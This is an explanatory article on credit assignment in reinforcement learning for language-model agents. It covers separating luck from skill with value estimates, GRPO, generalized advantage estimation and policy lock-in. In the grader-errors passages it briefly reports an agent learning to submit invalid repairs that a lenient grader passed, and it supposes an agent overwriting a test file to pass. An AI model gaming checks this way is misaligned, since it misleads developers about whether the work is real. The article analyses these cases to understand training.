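# Separating luck from skill in AI agents' trajectories with mid-episode value estimates

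## Luck, skill and reward in an agent's run

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error, making behaviour more likely when it is well rewarded. Developers use them to turn language models into agents, programs that run commands, search the web, edit files and respond to the results. The reward for such work usually arrives once, at the end, when the tests pass or fail. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and mentions one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. A developer may therefore have only one bit of information, success or failure, for judging more than 60 decisions.

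Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and chance makes it harder. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with the example of a lottery. Two people buy tickets and pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the money, but it was no better than the loser's, because in a fair lottery both tickets had the same expected payout. This is easy to see with one decision and one draw, but harder in an agent's run, where decisions and draws alternate for an hour before the result arrives.

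### The vocabulary

A *state* consists of the task, everything the agent has done and read so far, and the current condition of the files and servers it is working on, though the agent may see only part of this. An *action* is what the agent does next, which for a language-model agent is usually one whole turn of reasoning followed by a command. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so the same agent may act differently in the same state on different occasions. A *trajectory*, also called a run or rollout, is the sequence of states, actions and observations from the start of a task to its end.

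The *return*, G, is the total reward of a run. With an *outcome-only reward*, it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The formulas below set that factor to 1, so every value is a probability of success.

Three quantities then do most of the work:

- The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s if the current policy carries on. With a 0/1 reward it is the chance of success.
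- The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.
- The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the amount by which the action changes the expected return.

V(s) is the average of the action values in s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights. An action with a positive advantage is therefore better than what the agent does on average in that state, but not necessarily good. A mediocre action can have a positive advantage for a poor agent and lose it once training improves the agent. Pan and Schölkopf treat the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return and use it to divide a run's return into skill and luck.

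The developer has to estimate these numbers. A *Monte Carlo estimate* of V(s) is the average outcome of several fresh runs started from s. A *critic* is a network trained to predict V(s) without fresh runs. Many critics learn from the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, which is the reward at a step plus the next state's estimated value, minus the current state's estimated value.

### A coding agent with known values

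It helps to have a case in which every value is known. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a bug. It first works either carefully or sloppily, each with probability 0.5. It then needs a package server, which is up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2, whatever the agent did before. The run continues in either case. These are the chances of success at that point:

| First step | Value if server up (0.8) | Value if server down (0.2) | Q of the first step |
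|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sloppy | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last column follows from the other two. For careful work, its value is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52 + 0.08 = 0.60. For sloppy work, it is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The value of the starting state is the average of the two, 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. Careful work has an advantage of +0.10, and sloppy work has an advantage of −0.10.

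Next the agent picks one of two fixes, x with probability 0.4 or y with probability 0.6. After a sloppy start with the server up, x succeeds with chance 0.75 and y with chance 0.25. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, which agrees with the table. After a careful start with the server down, the chances are 0.70 and 0.20, and 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, which agrees too. (The other two states have fixes of their own, but their values are all that matters here.)

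An agent that worked sloppily but found the server up has a 0.45 chance of success, higher than the 0.40 chance of one that worked carefully but found it down. The choice of fix can widen this gap, leaving the sloppy agent with a 0.75 chance and the careful one with 0.20. Anyone who judged the first step by the final result of a single run would therefore often be wrong.

### How a reward changes the policy

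The basic training rule is short. Let the agent complete a run. For each action in it, compute a number, the *credit*. Then adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with positive credit become more probable in the states where the agent took them, and actions with negative credit less probable. Murphy gives the oldest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE, in a form that comes to this when the discount factor is 1:

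θ ← θ + η Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the size of the adjustment, and Gₜ for the reward from step t onwards. The gradient, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more probable. The bracketed term in front of it is the credit. Methods that use this kind of update are called *policy-gradient* methods, and they differ mainly in what they use as the credit.

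The b(sₜ) in the bracket is a *baseline*, which is subtracted from the return to give each action's credit. Without one, a 0/1 reward gives every action in a successful run a credit of 1 and every action in a failed run a credit of 0, so the agent learns nothing directly from failures. With a baseline of 0.5, these credits become +0.5 and −0.5.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and a term that multiplies all of them equally drops out on average. The choice of baseline therefore affects only the noise in the updates. Murphy notes that V(s) is the common choice. The credit then becomes Gₜ − V(sₜ), a single-run estimate of the advantage that is correct on average but can be far off for any one run.

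### Group-relative training

Using V(s) as a baseline requires estimating it. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic to do this alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek, raised two objections to this approach. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses extra memory and computing time. It is also hard to train the critic to be accurate at every earlier token when only the last token earns a reward.

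The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the critic. The current policy attempts the same task several times. The average reward of the group is the baseline, and each run's credit is

(reward of the run − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token of the run receives this same credit. If four of eight runs of a task succeed, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, that run gets about +2.65 and the seven failures about −0.38 each. If all eight succeed or all fail, every credit is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

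Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent, since their groups have small standard deviations. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, so the lone success in the example just given would earn 0.875 instead of 2.65. A third variant, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the three methods are different settings of one number, which determines how strongly each task counts but not which steps within a run get the credit.

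GRPO's good record suggests that a model can learn a great deal from credit that ignores the individual steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used GRPO with 16 attempts per question and simple rules that checked the final answer and its format, with no reward for the reasoning in between. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run.

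The group mean is limited because it estimates the value of only the starting state. For the coding agent, a large group would have a mean near 0.50, and every step of a successful run would receive the same positive credit, whether it was the careful start or the poorer of the two fixes. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO distinguishes successful from failed runs within a group, but not the decisions that make up each run. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter runs but becomes less and less informative over dozens of turns, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 and all the correct steps after it receive the same penalty.

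Some developers have gone back to critics for this reason. The KwaiKAT Team, which builds a coding agent, explains in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that it chose PPO over GRPO for long runs because GRPO assigns credit coarsely and its gradients are noisy. GRPO's groups were also a practical problem, because the software around a commercial agent often splits one session into several training samples with different beginnings, which makes it unclear which runs belong in the same group.

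### Three kinds of luck

"Luck" covers several things in an agent's run, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Some of the luck in an agent's run comes from its environment, as when a tool times out, a server is down or a web page fails to load. When the KwaiKAT Team audited a sample of early training runs, roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works. In the worst cases, one such failure left the agent with empty observations for about the next 40 steps. The team had at first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. After it fixed the faults, the error rate fell below 2% and training collapses became about a tenth as common.

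*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar but less dramatic result from a controlled experiment. Tools failed at random with a fixed probability during training, but not during testing. Low failure rates did little damage, but at 10%, learning was slower and more variable.

The usual remedy for an outright breakdown is to discard the run. *ClawGym II* (2026) excludes runs that hit an explicit sandbox failure from both the credit calculation and the update. Under a 0/1 reward, a crash caused by the server looks exactly like a genuine failure, so *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) removes crashed runs before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. It keeps a run that timed out because the agent wrote an infinite loop, and scores it 0. The paper states that it knows of no exact way to separate the two kinds of failure when the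 agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes.

Discarding the run is the wrong remedy when the coding agent's package server is down, though. The run continues, and a careful agent still succeeds 40% of the time. Servers will also be down in real use, and an agent that never trained on such runs would not learn to cope with outages.

**Chance in the agent's own later choices.** An agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so a run involves luck even when the environment is deterministic. Liu and colleagues note that in plain text generation, the text so far and the token the model picks fully determine the next state. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader are deterministic, so all the luck comes from the agent's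 sampling, which affects its follow-up queries, whether it stops early, and how it phrases the answer. They write that when the whole run receives a single credit, a good query in a failed run is punished and a wasted query in a lucky run is rewarded.

Whether an agent's choice counts as luck or skill depends on which step is being judged. If the coding agent starts sloppily and later picks fix x, the pick is good luck when we judge the sloppy start, but skill when we judge the step that made it. The state of the package server is luck whichever step we judge, because the agent doesn't choose it.

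**Grader errors.** A grader can pass a wrong result or fail a right one. The KwaiKAT Team found a bug in which certain settings on the remote sandbox overrode the system's own, so some graders read the wrong configuration. This corrupted the verdict on about 6–7% of samples. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a worse case, where a trained model graded software repairs in place of real test runs. In a comparison run, a version of this grader that gave its verdict without first reasoning about it passed too many invalid solutions. After about 20 training steps, the agent's runs became much shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid repairs that the grader accepted.

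In practice, the three differ in what happens when the agent tries again. The agent's own choices are redrawn on every run unless someone fixes the random numbers. Chance in the environment is usually redrawn too, but a search tool over a fixed collection returns the same unhelpful page to the same query every time, and an hour-long outage can hit every run in a group. Grader errors mostly recur. A test suite that misses a certain bug will miss it on every run, but a grader that is itself a language model may score the same work differently each time, so that part of its error is redrawn.

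Averaging over many runs therefore removes the first two kinds of luck but leaves most of the third. V(s) is by definition the expected return, and the grader sets the return, so a Monte Carlo estimate converges to the chance of *passing the grader*. A trick that fools the grader every time has a high action value and a large positive advantage, so it looks like skill by the measure used here. In the coding agent example, we assume the grader makes no mistakes, so 0.50 is the chance of fixing the bug.

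## Turning value estimates into credit for each step

The coding example gives the chance of success at every point in a run, so we can trace each change in that chance to its cause. Some changes come from the agent's choices and others from events it did not choose. Adding up each kind separately divides the run's result into skill and luck.

### An identity for skill and luck

Suppose first that nothing in the environment is random. Each action then leads to one certain next state, s′, and its action value is the reward at that step, r, plus V(s′). The advantage becomes

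A(s,a) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Now add up the advantages of all the steps in a run. The value of every state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the rewards and the starting value are left:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ)

In a deterministic environment, the agent's actions account for the entire gap between its actual return and its expected return at the start.

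Chance in the environment breaks the cancellation. The advantage of a sloppy start depends on the average value of the states that may follow, which is 0.40, but no run continues from an average. It continues from 0.45 if the server is up or from 0.20 if it is down. The sum of advantages misses this difference of +0.05 or −0.20, which is the luck term:

B = V(s′) − the average of V(s′) over the states that chance could have produced

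Pan and Schölkopf explain this term by treating nature as a second player. The agent's action leads to an intermediate position, made up of the state and the action. Nature then chooses the next state with fixed probabilities. After a sloppy start, the intermediate position is worth 0.40 and nature's move "server up" is worth 0.45. The difference, +0.05, is nature's advantage, and it equals B. Skill and luck are therefore both advantages, one the agent's and the other nature's. Nature's advantages also average to zero, as the agent's do: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.

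With both players included, the sum works again:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ Bₜ

In every run, not just on average, the return equals the expected return at the start plus the agent's skill plus its luck.

At the last step of the coding example, the same fix may pass or fail, so the reward itself is random. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a more general luck term that covers this case, B = r + V(s′) − Q(s,a). Nothing follows the last step, so V(s′) is zero and the luck is the result minus the chosen fix's chance of success.

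### Two runs in full

In the first run, the agent works sloppily, finds the server up, picks fix y and succeeds. In the second run, it works carefully, finds the server down, picks fix x and fails.

| Event | First run | Chance of success | Change | Second run | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | | 0.50 | |
| First step (skill) | sloppy | 0.40 | −0.10 | careful | 0.60 | +0.10 |
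| Server (luck) | up | 0.45 | +0.05 | down | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Fix (skill) | y | 0.25 | −0.20 | x | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Result (luck) | success | 1 | +0.75 | failure | 0 | −0.70 |

The first run's return of 1 is its starting value of 0.50, minus 0.30 of skill, plus 0.80 of luck. The second run's return of 0 is the same starting value, plus 0.40 of skill, minus 0.90 of luck. Both of the agent's choices were worse than its average in the successful run and better than its average in the failed run.

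Luck dominates the example as a whole, not just these two runs, which were chosen to make a point. Each term in the identity averages to zero given everything that happened before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. A 0/1 result with an even chance has a variance of 0.25. The choice between careful and sloppy work contributes 0.01 of this, and the server another 0.01. The remaining 0.23 comes from the choice of fix and the final result. The first step accounts for only 4% of the variance in results, even though careful work raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60.

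### What the identity counts as luck

"Luck" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In plain text generation, the chosen token fully determines the next state. So when a model solves a math problem without tools and the grader is also deterministic, B is zero at every token and the shorter identity applies. For an early token, the model's later sampling is still luck in the ordinary sense, but the identity counts it as the skill of the later tokens.

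Under the identity, a guess that most people would call lucky can count as skill. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and picks one of four letters with equal probability. Picking the right letter raises its chance of success from 0.25 to 1, so that token has an advantage of +0.75. This counts as skill because the same letter would be right every time the model met the question. Reinforcing it improves the score on that question, but there is no reason to expect it to help on others.

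Facts that the agent cannot see, by contrast, count as luck even if chance had nothing to do with them. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identity to such cases by replacing the state with the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed, done and received so far. Luck is then the part of the next observation and reward that could not be predicted from the history. For example, a file the agent never opened may already determine whether fix y will work. Given the agent's history, the chance is still 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 of luck.

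The amount of luck therefore depends on what the agent remembers. The same paper tests agents on Atari video games, which are deterministic except for randomness the experimenters add to the controls. In BattleZone, where the player drives a tank and sees only part of the surroundings, a network with memory predicted the next observation with much more certainty than one that saw only the last four frames. In Pong, where almost everything is on the screen, the two networks were about equally certain.

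Skill is always relative to the current policy, including what the policy does later in the run. Suppose the coding agent learns to pick fix x every time it has started sloppily and found the server up, and changes nothing else. That state is now worth 0.75 instead of 0.45, so a sloppy start is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.64, more than the 0.60 of a careful start. The sloppy start now has an advantage of +0.02 and the careful start one of −0.02, although neither way of working has changed. An advantage calculated for an earlier policy may therefore have the wrong sign for the current one.

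### Temporal-difference errors as credit

In practice, a developer has at best an estimate of V at each turn. Two successive estimates give the TD error of the step between them:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that if the values are exact, the average TD error of an action equals its advantage. In any one run, the TD error is A + B, the skill of the step plus the luck that immediately followed it. The four steps of the two runs get these credits:

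| Step | True advantage | Outcome-only credit | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy start, first run | −0.10 | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| Fix y, first run | −0.20 | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Careful start, second run | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Fix x, second run | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

With the baseline of 0.50, all four outcome-only credits have the wrong sign. Using TD errors corrects the sign only for the sloppy start. Its credit no longer depends on anything that happened after the agent reached the server, so it excludes the +0.75 of luck at the end, but it still includes the +0.05 from finding the server up.

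Fix y, however, is the last step, so there is no later state whose value could stand in for the result, and its TD error contains the full +0.75. The update from this run will make the poorer fix more likely. The careful start of the second run has a similar but smaller problem. The server was down, and the −0.20 of bad luck outweighs the +0.10 of skill.

A value estimate removes the luck of later steps, but a step's own luck stays in its TD error, and only averaging over many runs removes it. A sloppy start gets a TD error of −0.05 in the 80% of cases where the server is up and −0.30 in the 20% where it is down, which averages to its true advantage of −0.10. Fix y, in the same state, gets +0.55 a quarter of the time and −0.45 otherwise, which averages to −0.20.

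Outcome-only credit for a sloppy start also averages −0.10 (0.40 − 0.50), but its variance is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the TD error. To measure that average with a standard error of 0.02, a developer would need about 600 sloppy starts with outcome-only credit and about 25 with TD errors. TD errors don't reduce the number of runs needed to measure credit for the choice of fix, because the variance is about 0.19 with either method.

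### Estimating advantages directly

Since a TD error mixes a step's skill with its luck, it would be useful to estimate the two separately. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (DAE) attempts this by regression. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, train a network that outputs a number for every action in a state. Training adjusts the numbers so that, added up over a run, they come as close as possible to the run's return. In the version that also fits a starting value V̂, the network minimizes the average of

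(G − V̂(s₀) − Σₜ Â(sₜ,aₜ))²

The hats mark estimates. In each state, the estimated advantages must average to zero under the policy, so the network subtracts the average from its raw outputs. The paper proves that, with this constraint, the true advantages are the only solution for the actions the policy can reach. It describes the method as learning "to distribute the return rather than to predict it". When an action occurs in many runs, the method fits its advantage to all of them at once.

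This worked well in video games. Pan and colleagues compared DAE with generalized advantage estimation, the standard method described below, using the same PPO training for both. DAE had the higher average score in all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In 49 full Atari games, it did better in 32 and worse in 10, with no clear difference in the other seven.

The 2021 version has no luck terms. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* shows that the amount of noise this leaves depends on the environment. Subtracting the true advantages from the return leaves no variance in a deterministic environment, but it left 20% of the variance in a small test environment where 20% of the rewards were randomly removed.

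In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf add luck terms to the regression so that it can also learn from an older policy's runs. The luck terms made no difference in MinAtar's deterministic games. In its random games, the version with both skill and luck terms did best, followed by the one with only skill terms and then the one with neither. In their later experiment on 47 Atari games, setting the luck terms to zero lowered the reported average score from 2.79 to 1.75.

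This would be hard to use on a language-model agent. Subtracting the average over all actions is easy when the actions are a few joystick moves, but nobody can list every turn of text an agent might write. The luck terms also have to average to zero over everything that might have happened next, so the developer needs a model of how likely each tool output was. Pan and Schölkopf consider it an open question whether luck can be estimated easily without such a model. The methods for language-model agents described below use TD errors instead, and rely on averaging to cancel each step's own luck.

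### Generalized advantage estimation

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, gives each step its own TD error plus a shrinking share of the later ones. With a discount factor of 1, the credit is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, a step's credit is just its own TD error. When λ is 1, the intermediate value estimates in the sum of TD errors cancel, so the credit is the return from that step onwards minus V(sₜ). This is the single-run estimate that REINFORCE uses with V as its baseline.

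In the first run, the sloppy start receives credit of −0.05 + 0.55λ, which is −0.05 when λ is 0, about +0.47 when λ is 0.95, and +0.50 when λ is 1. The credit turns positive once λ exceeds about 0.09. The careful start of the second run receives −0.10 − 0.40λ, which is −0.10, −0.48 and −0.50 at the same values of λ. A high λ makes a step's credit depend more on the luck of later steps. With exact values, raising λ from 0 to 0.95 raises the variance of a sloppy start's credit from 0.01 to about 0.22, nearly the 0.24 of outcome-only credit.

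If the value estimates were exact, there would be no reason to set λ above 0. But when λ is low, errors in the estimates carry over into the credit. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0.50 everywhere. The two TD errors of the first run are then 0 and +0.50. At λ = 0, the first step gets no credit regardless of what the agent did or how the run ended, so the agent learns nothing about that step. At λ = 1, both steps get +0.50, as with outcome-only credit. GRPO amounts to the λ = 1 case, except that it also divides by the standard deviation.

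Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and stand up, and usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. A λ of 0 did badly because the critic's errors biased the credit too much.

The effect of a given λ depends on how many steps a run has, because a TD error k steps later has a weight of λᵏ. At 0.95, an event 20 turns later keeps 36% of its weight, but one 60 turns later keeps only 5%, so a lucky rescue at the end of a 64-turn run hardly affects the first turn's credit. If every token is a step, a λ of 0.95 gives almost no weight to most later events, and even 0.999 leaves less than 1% after 5,000 tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that token-level training needed a λ of exactly 1. With anything lower, the final reward had practically no influence on early tokens, and training diverged. When they treated each turn as one step, they could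 lower λ, and 0.9 worked best in an online-shopping task.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, assign credit to both turns and tokens. Their critic predicts a value before each turn and each token, and they run GAE separately on the two sequences, with a λ of 0.95 for turns and 1 for tokens. They then subtract the turn's average token credit from each token's credit, so that the turn's credit sets the overall level and the token credits only redistribute it within the turn. In an early comparison on household and shopping tasks, a mixture of turn and token credit had a higher success rate than either alone. However, these success rates were averaged over repeats that changed only the random sampling at test time, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

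TD errors can be computed without a trained critic. *GAGPO* (2026) estimates values from groups of runs, then assigns credit to each turn with a GAE-style calculation.

λ also affects a critic's training, because the same sum of TD errors can supply the critic's training targets. With λ below 1, those targets depend partly on the critic's own earlier predictions, and in a long text the final reward fades before it reaches the beginning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) therefore uses separate λ values for the policy and the critic. *VAPO* (2025) does the same and recommends λ = 1 for the critic, so that the critic learns from actual results while the policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

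### When a value is wrong

Suppose the critic overrates one state, estimating a 0.70 chance of success after a sloppy start with the server up when the true chance is 0.45. Its other estimates are correct. In the first run, the TD error is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 for the sloppy start and 1 − 0.70 = +0.30 for fix y.

With the correct value, the credits were −0.05 for the sloppy start and +0.55 for the fix. The credits must sum to +0.50 in both cases because the value of the middle state is added once and subtracted once. The error moved 0.25 of credit from the fix to the sloppy start, and a developer who checks only the total will not notice.

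More runs do not correct this error either. A sloppy start now gets +0.20 when the server is up and −0.30 when it is down, an average of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × (−0.30) = +0.10, but its true advantage is −0.10. The error does not average out as bad luck with the server would, because it has the same sign every time the agent reaches the overrated state, so training will keep pushing the agent towards sloppy work.

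On average, the wrong value doesn't affect the choice of fix. It lowers the average TD error of x from +0.30 to +0.05 and that of y from −0.20 to −0.45, so the gap between them is still 0.50. The value is only a baseline for the step after the state, so its error shifts every action's credit equally and cancels when the actions are compared. In the credit for the step before, the value takes the place of the result, so overrating the state gives too much credit to the actions that lead to it.

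A high λ reduces this error. With the overrated state, the average credit of a sloppy start is +0.10 − 0.20λ. That is +0.10 at a λ of 0, zero at 0.5, −0.09 at 0.95, and the correct −0.10 at 1. Schulman and colleagues state the general rule that a λ of 1 gives the right credit on average however bad the critic is, and that a lower λ adds bias only where the values are wrong.

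## Why outcome-only rewards can reinforce luck, and when they do not

Outcome-only credit is the λ = 1 case, so it is right on average even though it rewards every step of a lucky success. For example, the coding agent's sloppy starts earn +0.50 in the two out of five runs that succeed and −0.50 in the three that fail, so their average credit is −0.10, which is their true advantage.

For any action a in state s, the average return of all runs that take it is Q(s,a) by definition, so its average credit is Q(s,a) minus the baseline. That average includes good and bad luck after the action as often as they actually occur. The baseline is the same for every action in the state, so it drops out of the average update. Luck that is redrawn on every run therefore adds noise to the update without biasing it.

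The argument holds only if the reward measures what the developer wants and the runs come from the current policy. An older policy's runs average to that policy's action values instead. Even when both conditions are met, the argument holds only on average, and a real update uses a handful of runs.

### The cost in small samples

Suppose a group contains four sloppy starts and four careful ones, with success chances of 40% and 60% respectively. The sloppy starts look better if the number of sloppy successes plus the number of careful failures is more than four. Each of these eight possible events has a 40% chance, so the sloppy starts look better 17% of the time. The two kinds tie 23% of the time, when the total is exactly four.

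The total credit for the sloppy starts depends on how their number of successes compares with that of the other starts. In about one such group in six, the sloppy starts succeed more often, so training pushes the agent towards sloppy work. In almost a quarter, both kinds of start succeed equally often, and training doesn't push the agent either way. With 16 runs of each kind, the sloppy starts still succeed more often 9% of the time, and with 64 of each, about 1% of the time.

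### How an early accident gets locked in

Later groups would outweigh the misleading ones if the policy stayed the same, but each group changes the policy that produces the next. After an unlucky group, the agent is less likely to start carefully, so it has fewer chances to learn that careful work is better. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, call this a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating.

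Whether an agent stuck on a worse action ever tries the better one depends on how quickly the better action's probability falls. Suppose that probability starts at 1/2 and halves every time the agent picks the worse action. The chance of never picking the better action is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. If the probability instead falls more slowly, to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of missing the better action n times in a row is 1/(n+1), which shrinks to zero. Mei and colleagues prove a matching trade-off between speed and certainty for rewards observed without noise. If a method has no outside knowledge of the best action, and the gap between its expected reward and the best possible can shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, it has some chance of never finding that action.

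In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) produced lock-in with two actions that always gave rewards of 1 and 0, so the only randomness was in which action the agent sampled. They set the baseline to −1, which gave both actions positive credit and made whichever one the agent picked more likely. They trained with natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended up on the worse action, with the highest rate at the largest step size.

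Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this without changing the average update. Chung and colleagues prove that, for three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the lowest variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while one with higher variance always leads to the best policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient is certain to find the best action if it uses V as the baseline and takes suitably small steps. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

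Plain policy gradient is safer. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single decision with noisy rewards, it finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. As an action's probability approaches 1, the updates that favour it shrink, so the agent never stops trying the others, and lucky rewards alone don't make lock-in permanent. But the proof assumes endless training, and Mei and colleagues note that in problems with many states the guaranteed speed of learning can be exponentially small.

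In a training run of realistic length, an action can become so rare that it is unlikely to recover. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates GRPO-style training on a policy with 300 possible responses, including two sets of equally correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, one set became so rare within 1,000 updates that a group would contain less than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 updates.

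Chance can make one of several equally good actions more common, and the average update can then widen the gap. The average update to an action's parameter is the action's probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good actions gets the larger update. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO's average dynamics, the correct solution that starts out most common eventually crowds out the other correct ones.

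Losing one of two equally good solutions doesn't lower the success rate on that task, but it leaves the agent with fewer approaches to fall back on. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a given rare solution:

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

N is the group size, μ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that it succeeds by the rare route. The first term is the chance that the group lacks the rare solution. The other two subtract the cases where every attempt succeeds without it or every attempt fails, since those groups provide no learning signal. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the chance that a group provides a learning signal but lacks the rare solution is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The chance is highest for mid-sized groups because small ones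 often provide no learning signal and large ones usually include the rare solution. The proposed remedy gives less weight to groups with many successes. With groups of eight, it raised the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts at mathematics problems from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Grader errors that recur

More runs remove the luck that is redrawn each time, and with enough of them careful work still looks better despite random grader errors. Suppose a grader randomly passes 90% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones. Careful starts then pass 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62% of the time and sloppy ones 48%. The gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.14 because it is multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the grader's two pass rates. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as the difference in pass rates is positive.

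A grader that repeatedly accepts the same wrong answer keeps rewarding it, and more runs only reinforce that answer. The problem barely shows in the grader's overall error rate. If the coding agent could pass by overwriting the test file, and tried this in 1% of runs, the trick would add only one wrong verdict per hundred runs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between random errors and systematic ones, which depend on what the model wrote. It finds that systematic false passes can stall or ruin training. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that false passes did not increase on average with real but weak test suites.

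### Imitating runs with high returns

Some training methods imitate good runs instead of assigning credit to individual actions. When returns can take many values, this can reinforce luck no matter how much data there is.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 a tenth of the time and −5 otherwise. Every run that returned 10 took the gamble, so an agent trained to imitate those runs will always gamble and get −3.5 on average. More data cannot help, because keeping only the runs that returned 10 discards the 90% of gambles that lost.

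The Decision Transformer can reinforce lucky actions. It learns to predict the next action from the state and the return that the run went on to achieve, and at test time the user asks for a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that asking for a lower return doesn't fix the problem. In its example, a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble that averages −2.5 sometimes returns 1 as well. A third of the runs that returned 1 took the gamble, so an agent asked for a return of 1 also gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

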